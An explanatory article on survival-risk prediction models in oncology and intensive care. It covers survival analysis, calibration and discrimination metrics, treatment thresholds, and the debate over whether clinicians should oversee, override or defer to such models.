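# Clinician oversight of survival-risk models

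## What survival-risk models estimate and which decisions they inform

A survival-risk model is a statistical or machine-learned model that estimates a patient's probability of dying, or of surviving, within a stated time. The probability it gives for one patient, such as a 30% risk of death within six months, is the predicted risk. Cancer medicine relies heavily on such forecasts for decisions ranging from choosing a treatment to moving a patient into palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in people with life-limiting illness.

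Researchers have built more than 400 models that predict death in breast cancer alone, according to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025). Far fewer models are used in patient care. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, 51 of them on predicting death or survival, and found that only 21 of the 121 had reached prospective deployment or clinical use. Hospitals that use a model usually deliver its output through clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations, and leave the decision to the clinician.

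### Survival, hazard and censoring

The basic quantity is the survival function, S(t), which is the probability that a patient is still alive at time t after some starting point, such as diagnosis. The risk of death by time t is 1 − S(t). *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the survival function with data from 825 women treated for ovarian cancer in Edinburgh. Five years after diagnosis, S(t) was 0.29, so the five-year risk of death was 71%. About a third of the women died in the first year, so the curve fell steeply at the start and flattened later.

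The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which patients who have survived to time t die at that time. Adding up the hazard from the start of follow-up to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t). The survival function is S(t) = exp(−H(t)), so the hazard determines the survival function and vice versa. For example, a patient with a constant hazard of 0.06 a month has a cumulative hazard of 0.36 after six months. Since exp(−0.36) is about 0.70, the patient's six-month risk of death is about 30%.

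Estimates of these quantities from patient data must account for censoring, which occurs when follow-up stops before a patient's death is observed, because the study ends or the patient moves away or stops attending. Suppose that 100 patients enter a study. Ten die in the first three months, 30 then move away, and 12 of the remaining 60 die in the next three months. Discarding the 30 who moved gives a six-month risk of death of 31% (22 of 70), while counting them as survivors gives 22%. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes each patient for as long as they were followed. It multiplies the proportions who survived each period, 90/100 and 48/60, which gives a six-month survival of 72% and a risk of 28%.

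The method works only if patients who drop out are as likely to die later as those who stay. That assumption fails when people leave a trial because they are getting worse. Some new studies still discard censored patients. In *Externally Validated Longitudinal GRU Model for Visit-Level 180-Day Mortality Risk*, Mencia-Ledo, Noaeen and Shakeri (2026) built a model for advanced prostate cancer and left out every clinic visit that had neither a recorded death nor 180 days of follow-up after it. Collins and colleagues warn that this practice can produce wrong risk estimates.

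### From patient data to a predicted risk

The simplest kind of model is a points score. Its developers fit a regression to give each patient characteristic a weight, then round the weights to whole numbers that a clinician can add up at the bedside. The clinician needs a lookup table to convert the total into a probability, because a score of 7 on its own shows only that the prognosis is worse than with a score of 6. The systematic review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* found that developers had presented 62 of 120 models as simplified scores. Developers still produce them, and *A time-updated scoring system derived from a nomogram to predict 3-month mortality* offers one for people on long-term haemodialysis.

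Cox regression, the traditional workhorse for survival data, models the hazard:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(score)

The score is a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics, and the baseline hazard h₀(t) is the same for everyone. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (2026), a paper on artificial medical records, gives the patient's survival function as S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(score), where S₀(t) is the baseline survival. The predicted risk is 1 − S(t). If baseline survival at six months is 0.90 and a patient's score multiplies the hazard by 3.4, S is 0.90^3.4, or about 0.70, and the predicted risk is 30%. In a hospital where baseline survival is 0.95, the same score gives a risk of 16%, though the ranking of patients stays the same. According to Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, Cox models are awkward to check on new patients because predictions depend on a baseline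 that the model leaves unspecified. Cox models also assume that each characteristic multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout follow-up. O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*, note that results can mislead when this assumption fails, and that estimates become unstable when there are many variables and few deaths.

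Developers turned to machine learning partly because health records contain so many variables. In a well-known early study from the University of Pennsylvania, *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer* (2019), Parikh, Manz and colleagues reduced the records of 26,525 patients to 559 variables each, including age, sex, counts of diagnosis codes and laboratory results from the previous 180 days. They fitted models on 70% of the patients and tested them on the rest. One model used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model estimates the probability of death within 180 days.

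Other designs estimate how survival changes over time. A random survival forest averages many trees that split patients into groups with different survival, and DeepSurv replaces the weighted sum in Cox's model with a neural network. *EveryQuery* (2026), a general-purpose model for health records, estimates survival curves for death and other events at 16 horizons between one day and one year.

### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

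Discrimination and calibration are separate measures of a model's quality. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk die.

| Patient | Model A: six-month risk | Model B: six-month risk | Died within six months |
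|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8% | yes |
| 2 | 70% | 7% | no |
| 3 | 50% | 5% | yes |
| 4 | 30% | 3% | yes |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | no |
| 6 | 18% | 1.8% | no |
| 7 | 12% | 1.2% | no |
| 8 | 10% | 1% | no |
| 9 | 6% | 0.6% | no |
| 10 | 4% | 0.4% | no |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination by comparing each patient who died with each who survived. Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs. Model A gives the higher risk to the patient who died in 19 of them, so its AUC is 19/21, or 0.90. In the other two pairs, it gives patient 2, who survived, a higher risk than patients 3 and 4, who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For censored data, the C-index similarly measures how often the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died first.

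Adding up the predicted risks gives a crude check of calibration. Model A's add up to 3.0 expected deaths, and three patients died. With only ten patients, luck could easily produce or hide a discrepancy, so proper assessments plot predicted against observed risk across the whole range, in far larger groups. Model B's risks are a tenth of model A's and add up to 0.3 deaths, but its AUC is still 0.90 because it ranks the patients in the same order. A clinic that acts on risks of 30% or more would pick out four patients with model A, three of whom died, and none with model B. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point about a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then be advised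 against the more extensive surgery.

The Brier score detects this kind of failure. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. Model A scores 0.14 and model B scores 0.27. Predicting the average risk of 30% for everyone would score 0.21, so model B's predictions are less accurate than that by this measure, although it ranks patients well.

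Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, developed a model of hospital death on intensive-care records from Boston and applied it to 54,696 stays in 205 other hospitals. It ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.81, but its raw probabilities were less accurate than assigning every patient the average mortality (Brier scores of 0.174 and 0.105, where lower is better). The raw risks were far too high because the developers had trained the model on roughly equal numbers of deaths and survivors, although only about one patient in eight died. Recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing the ranking, lowered the Brier score to 0.088. Even then, predictions for the outside hospitals were too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients, and Uddin and colleagues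 conclude that any new hospital would need to recalibrate the model on its own patients.

In the prostate cancer study, a random survival forest reached a C-index of 0.86 on patients from a second trial, but its predicted probabilities fit those patients poorly. Mencia-Ledo and colleagues preferred a neural network, despite its additional false alarms, because its probabilities were more accurate.

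Newer types of model often improve discrimination less than might be expected. In the Pennsylvania data, the AUC was 0.86 for logistic regression, 0.87 for gradient boosting and 0.88 for a random forest, and the differences were not statistically significant. O'Donnell and colleagues, however, found gains from machine learning in almost all cancer types, though the methods varied greatly between studies. Better information can help as much as a better algorithm. Laboratory results and diagnosis codes contain little information about how a patient feels or functions, and in *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms Incorporating Electronic Health Record Data*, adding patients' own reports raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.86 at a specialist cancer centre.

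### What a 30% risk says about one patient

If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% six-month risk die within six months. Clinicians cannot determine from that figure which patients will die, because even with the best possible model, two patients with the same recorded data can have different outcomes. A patient given a 30% risk who lives for years does not prove the model wrong.

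Survival-risk models also face a more basic difficulty, which statisticians call the reference class problem. Every patient belongs to many groups, such as women over 70, women over 70 with low albumin, and women over 70 with low albumin who still walk to the shops. Each group has its own death rate, and the choice of variables determines which rate is used as the patient's risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that truly individual risks do not exist.

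Barreñada and colleagues also measured how much defensible models can disagree. They built 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the modelling method, the definitions of the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 patients in each training set, the average AUC was above 0.9, but the central 95% of estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority for a given patient. Larger training sets barely reduced this disagreement. The outcome was cancer, not death, so the exact figures do not carry over to survival-risk models, but those models involve the same choices. Barreñada and colleagues do not think this makes models useless, since a decision strategy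 can improve results across a population even when the individual estimates are unreliable.

A predicted risk also does not measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with a treatment and without it. A patient with a 30% predicted risk may benefit greatly from a drug or not at all. The prediction partly reflects the care that earlier patients received. Clift (2025) points out in *How Outcome Prediction Could Aid Clinical Practice* that this care includes treatment that began after the moment of prediction.

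### Three uses

Some clinicians use predicted risks to choose or withhold a treatment. An oncologist may spare a low-risk patient chemotherapy, or a surgeon may advise against an operation if the patient is unlikely to live long enough to benefit. Calibration is very important for these decisions because they depend on whether the risk is above or below a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from weighing medical harms and benefits. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, while acting at 30% means accepting up to a little over two.

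A predicted risk can also prompt a conversation or a referral, for example to palliative care. The usual aim is a serious illness conversation, a structured talk between clinician and patient about prognosis, goals and treatment preferences. Parikh and colleagues gave 15 clinicians weekly lists of patients whose six-month risk was 30% or more, a cut-off taken from expert consensus and an earlier project. Some hospitals use a vendor's product for this, such as the Epic End of Life Care Index. In the randomized trial *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, predictions combined with nudges to oncology clinicians raised the share of high-risk encounters with such a conversation from 3.4% to 13.5%. A false alarm does less harm here than in treatment, since these talks are appropriate at any stage of cancer. But the meaning of a fixed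 cut-off depends on the model's calibration. Flagging the top 2% of patients in the Pennsylvania test data required a cut-off of 33% for logistic regression and 15% for gradient boosting, which underestimated risk throughout.

Survival-risk models are also used to rank patients for scarce care, where each patient's place depends on everyone else's. Their scores help allocate donor organs, and some crisis plans for intensive care rely on them. If only the order counts, discrimination matters most, and an error that inflates all risks equally doesn't change the ranking. But an error confined to one group of patients moves that whole group up or down the queue.

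### Four degrees of clinician involvement

A clinician may have much or little to decide, depending on how a prediction is used. Suppose a clinic wants a serious illness conversation with every patient whose predicted risk of death is above 30%, and one patient's risk is 34%. If the prediction is used only to inform, the clinician sees the figure in the record and decides how to respond. If it is used to recommend, the software also displays advice to hold the conversation. If it is used to set a default, the software books an appointment, which goes ahead unless the clinician cancels it. If the system is fully automated, the software books the appointment without any clinician input.

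Under clinician oversight, a clinician sees the model's output, can depart from it, and is accountable for the decision. All but the last of these set-ups allow such oversight and let the clinician override the model, which means deciding to act against its output or recommendation. When a busy clinician does nothing, a default action goes ahead, but a prediction offered only as information has no effect. The stakes also depend on the use, since a default that books a conversation is much less serious than one that withholds a treatment.

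There are three views on how much of the decision should rest with the clinician. The prevailing view is that the model should inform and the clinician should decide. Barreñada and colleagues hold this view because individual estimates are so uncertain, and say algorithms should "inform, not dictate" care. The actuarial view is that clinicians should normally follow a tested formula that predicts better than experts, because overriding it will on average make decisions worse. The third view is that hospitals cannot count on clinicians' review to make a poor model safe, because clinicians miss too many of its mistakes, partly through automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions).

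## The case for leaving the decision with the clinician

The prevailing view is that the model should inform the decision and the clinician should make it. People can hold this view and still accept that models forecast death more accurately than doctors. Its defenders argue that clinicians have facts the model lacks, that a probability alone does not determine what to do, that someone must be accountable for the decision, and that patients should hear a prognosis from a person they trust. These arguments support different roles for the clinician, some of which do not require making the final decision.

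### Facts missing from the model

A model's estimate reflects only the variables that its developers chose and the hospital recorded, but a clinician may know something else that matters. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, gave the standard example. A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard that estimate, even if the formula is more accurate than human judgement on ordinary evenings.

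Doctors sometimes have information that a model's inputs leave out. Suppose a model puts a man with kidney failure at a 30% risk of dying within six months, but this morning he told his doctor that he wants to stop dialysis. Most people who stop die within weeks. His laboratory results and diagnosis codes don't reflect that conversation, so the doctor should disregard the 30%. New information can also improve a prognosis. If a patient's predicted risk was high because an infection caused abnormal blood tests, and antibiotics have since cured the infection, the patient's outlook is better than predicted.

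The argument assumes that the clinician knows a relevant fact, that the prediction does not already reflect it, and that the clinician can judge how much it changes the risk. Clinicians often do know such facts. Adding patients' own reports to one cancer model improved its ranking of patients, so the records had left out useful information. It is harder to be sure whether the prediction already reflects a fact. A doctor who raises a woman's estimated risk because she looks frail may count her frailty twice if the model includes her low albumin and recent hospital admissions. Judging the size of the effect is harder still, because few facts are as decisive as a patient stopping dialysis.

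A clinician who makes the broken-leg argument accepts the statistics and claims only that they omit something important about this patient. Some critics of statistical prediction, such as the psychologist Gordon Allport in the 1940s, went much further and denied that group frequencies apply to individuals at all. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. That objection would apply equally to a doctor's experience, which also comes from other patients.

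*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case, using an imaginary AI system. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners and a fear of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues also stress tacit knowledge, the "gut feeling" that doctors acquire over years of practice.

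None of these facts is as decisive as a broken leg. The history of bleeding is probably already in the record, and looking stable is a weak sign. The patient's fear is a good reason to choose a different treatment, but it is a preference and doesn't affect the forecast's accuracy.

Meehl saw that his example was unusual. The broken leg is certain, its effect on the evening is almost certain, and broken legs are too rare for anyone to have built them into the formula. In 1989 he and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

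Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 100 patients will die within six months, and gets 80 right. For five of the 20 it gets wrong, the clinician knows a decisive fact. Overriding the formula for only those five raises the total to 85. But suppose the clinician also overrides it on weaker grounds for 15 other patients, and the formula was right about 12 of them. Those overrides correct three errors and create 12, so the total falls to 76, lower than the 80 the formula got right on its own.

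Defenders of the clinician's role can accept this and propose a stricter rule. A clinician who overrides a predicted risk because the model lacked information should be able to name the fact, show that the model did not use it, and explain why its effect is large. Official guidance is rarely this specific. Pozzi and colleagues cite advice from the American Medical Association (AMA) in 2024 and the World Health Organization in 2021 that clinicians must be able to override AI systems, and object that such guidance does not specify when they should. A clinician could therefore follow the guidance while rejecting sound advice out of dislike for algorithms.

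A hospital that records the reasons for overrides can also improve its model. If doctors keep overriding it because of the same fact, developers can add that fact as a variable. Clinicians would then need to watch only for the rare exceptions, though no model will include all of those. To judge how often clinicians' corrections help in practice, we need to look at the studies that compare doctors with models.

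### The same risk, different decisions

Even with a perfectly calibrated risk of 30%, a clinician must still decide what to do. In the 1970s, two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published the standard account of how to make that decision. They considered a doctor who does not know whether a patient has a disease, has no further test to order, and must choose whether to treat.

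Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B is the benefit of needed treatment: how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it. H is the harm of needless treatment: how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. Treating everyone with probability p brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when

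p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. Suppose two patients each have a 30% risk. For the first, the benefit of needed treatment is four times the harm of needless treatment, so B = 4, H = 1 and the threshold is 20%. The average benefit is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and the average harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the doctor should treat. The second patient would suffer more from side effects and gain less, which makes the benefit and harm equal, so B = 1, H = 1 and the threshold is 50%. The average benefit is now 0.3 and the average harm is 0.7, so the doctor should not treat this patient, even though the predicted risk is the same.

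The formula needs a change before anyone applies it to survival. Pauker and Kassirer's p is the probability of having a disease, whereas a survival-risk model predicts death, which is the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that using the risk of an outcome as p counts the outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and asking how high the risk without treatment must be. Their threshold is

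v × h / r

Here h is the probability that the treatment causes serious harm, and r is the proportion by which it reduces the risk of death. The patient's values determine v, which measures how bad that harm would be compared with dying.

Suppose a treatment cuts the risk of death by a quarter but leaves 10% of patients with a permanent disability. Among 100 patients with a 30% risk of death, it prevents between seven and eight deaths and disables ten people. A patient who thinks the disability would be a fifth as bad as death should accept the treatment, because it is worthwhile for them at any risk above 0.2 × 0.10 / 0.25, or 8%. If they think the disability would be as bad as death, the threshold rises to 40% and they should decline. The calculation also requires the treatment's effect on the risk of death, which a predicted risk does not supply.

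Any fixed cut-off contains a judgement of this kind, even if nobody made it deliberately. Djulbegovic and colleagues give the example of people who have had a blood clot in a vein. Many guidelines classify a five-year risk of another clot as high if it exceeds 30% and low if it is 3% or less, but it is unclear how anyone calculated those figures. The 30% cut-off that some cancer clinics use for serious illness conversations raises the same question. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, 30% is the right cut-off if a needed conversation does about 2.3 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Since a needless conversation does little harm, patients' interests alone would suggest a lower cut-off. Clinicians' limited time may justify 30%, but that is a judgement about resources, which the model cannot make.

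The argument so far shows that someone must supply the values, but not that it should be a doctor. The values are the patient's, and a doctor may guess them badly. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, examined this problem through Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, Watson ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored quality of life. McDougall warns that fixed and hidden values in such systems could bring back paternalism, in which doctors act on their own idea of what is good for the patient. But she also sees an opportunity for developers to build "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's values and goals. Such a tool might let a patient rate how bad a disability would be, then calculate the threshold without the doctor's opinion.

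*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Alice, a cancer patient, cares more about living longer than about comfort, because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy fits her values best. An algorithm designed to maximise length of life might still recommend palliative care, perhaps because even chemotherapy is unlikely to keep her alive until the birth. If the algorithm gives no reasons, Bob cannot tell whether it has found something he missed, so he does not know whether to follow it, even if he knows that its goal roughly matches Alice's.

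The example also shows why it can be hard to enter a patient's values into a tool. Alice wants to be alive on a particular date, which a sliding scale from comfort to length of life would not capture. A survival-risk model that handled the effect of chemotherapy properly could directly estimate her chance of living to that date, but only after Bob, or someone like him, had found out that the date mattered to her.

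How much this matters depends on how settled patients' values are. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes several accounts of the doctor's role. In one, the doctor supplies information and the patient supplies values, and software could do much of the doctor's part. In others, the doctor helps patients work out what they value, or deliberates with them about it. People who have just learned that they may die within months often need that help. McDougall's objection therefore succeeds against doctors setting the threshold themselves, but her proposal still leaves clinicians plenty to do, and she wants AI to support them in making decisions with patients.

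### Who answers for the decision

Defenders of the prevailing view often argue that a clinician must make the decision because someone has to be accountable for it. Someone has to answer a patient who asks why she is not having surgery, or a family who asks why a treatment went wrong, and a model cannot apologise, lose a licence or pay damages. But accountability involves several duties, including giving reasons, obtaining consent and answering for harm, and a clinician could perform some of them even if a formula had in effect made the decision.

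Giving reasons is the clearest example. Doctors already explain decisions they did not make, such as a hospital's rule about who qualifies for an operation. Pozzi and colleagues argue that clinicians must be able to reconstruct for the patient the reasons behind a treatment. A doctor who follows a points score can do this by listing the characteristics that added points, but one who follows a neural network may only be able to say that the model has been accurate for similar patients at this hospital. That is a good reason to believe the forecast, but it does not explain why this patient's risk is high.

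Doctors' judgements are not always easy to explain either. In *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (2019), Beil, Proft and colleagues compare the opacity of AI models with that of human thinking, and note that intensive-care doctors already use conventional risk scores as "black boxes". They see a difference in that people who doubt a doctor's conclusion can ask the doctor to justify it. This supports having a clinician who can explain the decision and respond to challenges, but it does not require that clinician to have formed an independent prognosis.

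To give consent, a patient needs an explanation and must also be able to ask about alternatives and refuse what the doctor proposes. That discussion is pointless if the doctor has no power to change the plan, so the clinician needs authority to depart from the model's output, at least when the patient wants something else. It is less clear whether the doctor must also tell the patient that they used a model. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, says this duty is commonly accepted but rejects it.

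Fairness also requires that whoever answers for harm have authority over the decision. If a hospital forbids its doctors to override a model, it makes little sense to blame a doctor for following a bad prediction, because the hospital made the decision when it adopted the rule. But a doctor who can override the model can reasonably be held responsible for following it. If she knows its record at her hospital and has looked for a decisive fact missing from its data and found none, she can defend acting on the predicted risk much as she would defend relying on a laboratory test.

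Accountability is therefore a good argument for clinician oversight, but not against the actuarial view, because a clinician can be accountable for a decision and still follow a tested formula in nearly every case.

Holding clinicians accountable could also become a way of shifting blame onto them. A hospital could buy a poor model, give its doctors two minutes per patient to check the output, and hold them responsible for every mistake. The World Medical Association (WMA), an international federation of doctors' organisations, tried to address this in an October 2025 statement on AI. The WMA holds that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician. It also wants developers, hospitals and physicians to share legal liability in proportion to their roles, "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone". The two demands are compatible if physicians answer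 for how they use a model and the other parties answer for its quality and for the conditions in which physicians work, though the law may divide liability differently.

Pozzi and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosophers Kempt and Nagel to require another doctor's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the physician's. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a model cannot. Beil and colleagues similarly recommend a team meeting when staff and a well-tested model give different prognoses. Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and that the second doctor might propose yet another treatment. Delay matters less for many uses of survival-risk models, because a referral to palliative care or a conversation about the end of life can usually wait a day.

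### Hearing a prognosis from a person

A prognosis can itself do harm. Beil and colleagues warn that telling patients a probability taken from a group of other people may cause false hope, false despair or lasting uncertainty. An overly optimistic forecast can lead to treatment that has no chance of working, and an overly pessimistic one can change treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. Beil and colleagues want doctors to consider the beliefs and expectations of patients and their families, and to make decisions with them.

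In intensive care, patients are often too ill to take part in decisions, so relatives must decide under great strain. Few relatives can understand the medical facts in time, let alone how a model works. Beil and colleagues conclude that decisions in intensive care depend heavily on trust. A family that trusts a doctor may accept a painful forecast from them that it would reject from a screen. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) raise a related worry in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, where they ask what care looks like if clinicians deal with data as much as with people.

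Beil and colleagues go too far in claiming that predicted mortalities of 10% and 90% do not differ objectively for a single patient, on the grounds that probabilities have no meaning for an individual case. If that were true, families would have no reason to ask about the odds. A doctor who treated both groups of patients the same way would also make many more mistakes than one who told them apart. The treatment threshold provides a better reason for their conclusion, because people with the same risk can reasonably want different things. Their practical advice is still sensible. They suggest observing the patient for a while longer when doctors and families cannot agree, since the course of the illness often makes the prognosis clearer.

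A weakness of the argument from trust is that telling someone a prognosis and deciding what to do about it are different tasks. A kind and skilful doctor could deliver a forecast, and even a recommendation, that came entirely from a formula. Defenders of the argument also cannot assume that patients trust doctors' forecasts. Beil and colleagues themselves cite evidence that patients have rather little confidence in doctors' ability to predict outcomes.

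The conversations the argument describes often do not happen. In the trial of nudges to cancer clinicians, serious illness conversations with high-risk patients were rare at first, and became about four times as common once clinicians received a model's predictions along with the nudges. In that setting, the model increased the human contact that defenders of the clinician's role want to protect.

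A conversation about prognosis often changes what has to be decided. Suppose a clinic's model flags a man as having a 34% risk of dying within six months. His doctor plans to discuss another round of chemotherapy, but during the conversation he says he mainly wants to stay out of hospital until his daughter's wedding. The doctor now has a different decision to make, which neither of them could have described beforehand. This is a strong reason to leave such decisions with clinicians and patients.

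A doctor's loyalty to the patient is a much weaker reason to leave the decision with the clinician when hospitals use a model to rank people for scarce care, because a doctor who is loyal to one patient will find it hard to be fair to the others. Beil and colleagues concede that a fully autonomous system might best serve justice for society as a whole, but they think it would violate human autonomy and lack empathy.

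### What the medical associations ask for

The WMA's 2025 statement, which replaced one from 2019, requires a "physician-in-the-loop". A licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. Read literally, this would stop a clinic from letting a survival-risk model book conversations by default, because the booking would be made before a physician had reviewed the prediction. But the WMA accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if humans remain accountable. It does not list those tasks, so a hospital cannot tell from the statement whether booking an appointment is one of them.

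In the same statement, the WMA says that patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse the use of AI and ask for an assessment by humans alone. It calls for additional safeguards in life-and-death decisions if nobody can fully explain the model's output. It also wants physicians to practise regularly without AI so that they keep the skills to override it, and hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to final decisions. With these records and data on patient outcomes, a hospital could check whether its doctors too often override the model for exceptions that don't justify it.

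At the World Health Assembly in 2026, the WMA joined organisations representing 47 million dentists, nurses, pharmacists, physicians and physiotherapists in declaring that AI must support, not replace, the relationship between patients and health professionals.

The AMA, the largest association of doctors in the United States, adopted policies in June 2026 stating that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. The policies cover insurers as well as hospitals. The AMA opposes insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when they decide whether to pay for care, and wants them to disclose the clinical logic behind refusals. It also maintains that an AI system cannot hold a medical licence (*Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*).

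In August 2026 the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the physician's role. It includes human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among the duties that will remain with physicians (Owens, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today". In the same week, the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and his co-authors argued in a *JAMA* opinion piece that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

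The WMA and the AMA represent doctors, who have an interest in keeping their authority. Their statements are good evidence of what the profession regards as its duties, but they cannot establish that patients do better when a physician makes the final decision. The AMA's position may also be less absolute than it appears. In October 2026 it issued a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The framework's central principle, as reported in Bruce (2026), *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, implies that a system with good enough evidence could be given some authority. Similarly, Beil and colleagues wrote in 2019 that once there is conclusive evidence that prognostic models benefit patients, the models will probably become the standard, and doctors who depart from them will have to justify it.

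## Two cases against relying on the clinician's review

Clinicians' review reduces mistakes only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Two groups of critics doubt that they do. Holders of the actuarial view think clinicians override good models too often. Other critics, many of them scholars of law and technology, think clinicians leave too many of a bad model's errors uncorrected, and want hospitals to check the model itself instead of counting on a busy doctor to check each prediction.

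### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, started the modern dispute. Meehl collected about 20 studies in which experts and a formula had predicted the same thing, such as students' grades or whether prisoners would break parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, classify prediction methods by how they combine information, whatever kind of information it is. A method is clinical if a person weighs the information informally, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues, and mechanical if a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the answer. A doctor's impressions can therefore contribute to a mechanical prediction. For example, a doctor might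 rate each patient's frailty from 1 to 5, and an equation might then combine that rating with age and blood results.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies in health and human behaviour that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical prediction. Mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight. On average, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate. Its advantage did not depend on the type of expert or their experience.

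Almost half of these studies were ties. Holders of the actuarial view think a tie favours the formula, because it costs less than an expert's time. Defenders of the clinician can answer that when the two are equally accurate, a hospital loses little by letting its doctors use their own judgement.

### Why crude formulas do well

The formulas in most of these studies are linear, which means that they multiply each variable by a weight and add up the results. Researchers normally choose the weights that best fit past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 paper by Robyn Dawes, describes tests that he and Bernard Corrigan ran without fitting the weights. They put all the variables on the same scale and made sure each counted in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, raised a student's predicted grades. Then they picked the sizes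 of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each set of data. They also tried giving every variable the same weight.

The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives the results for weights fitted to some of the cases and tested on others.

| Prediction task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
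|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Random weights beat the average human judge in all four tasks, and equal weights did better still. In three of the four, equal weights also beat fitted ones, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance. But the judges who predicted first-year grades were graduate students, so the results in those two rows are weak evidence about experts. The 29 judges in the first row were clinical psychologists, and random weights barely beat their average. Five of the 29 beat equal weights, and none beat the best-fitting formula.

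Random weights work because formulas that count the same facts in the same direction tend to give similar scores. For example, if two unrelated facts are measured on the same scale, and one formula gives double weight to the first while another gives double weight to the second, their scores have a correlation of 0.80. This also helps explain why the weights in a points score can be rounded to whole numbers without ranking patients much worse.

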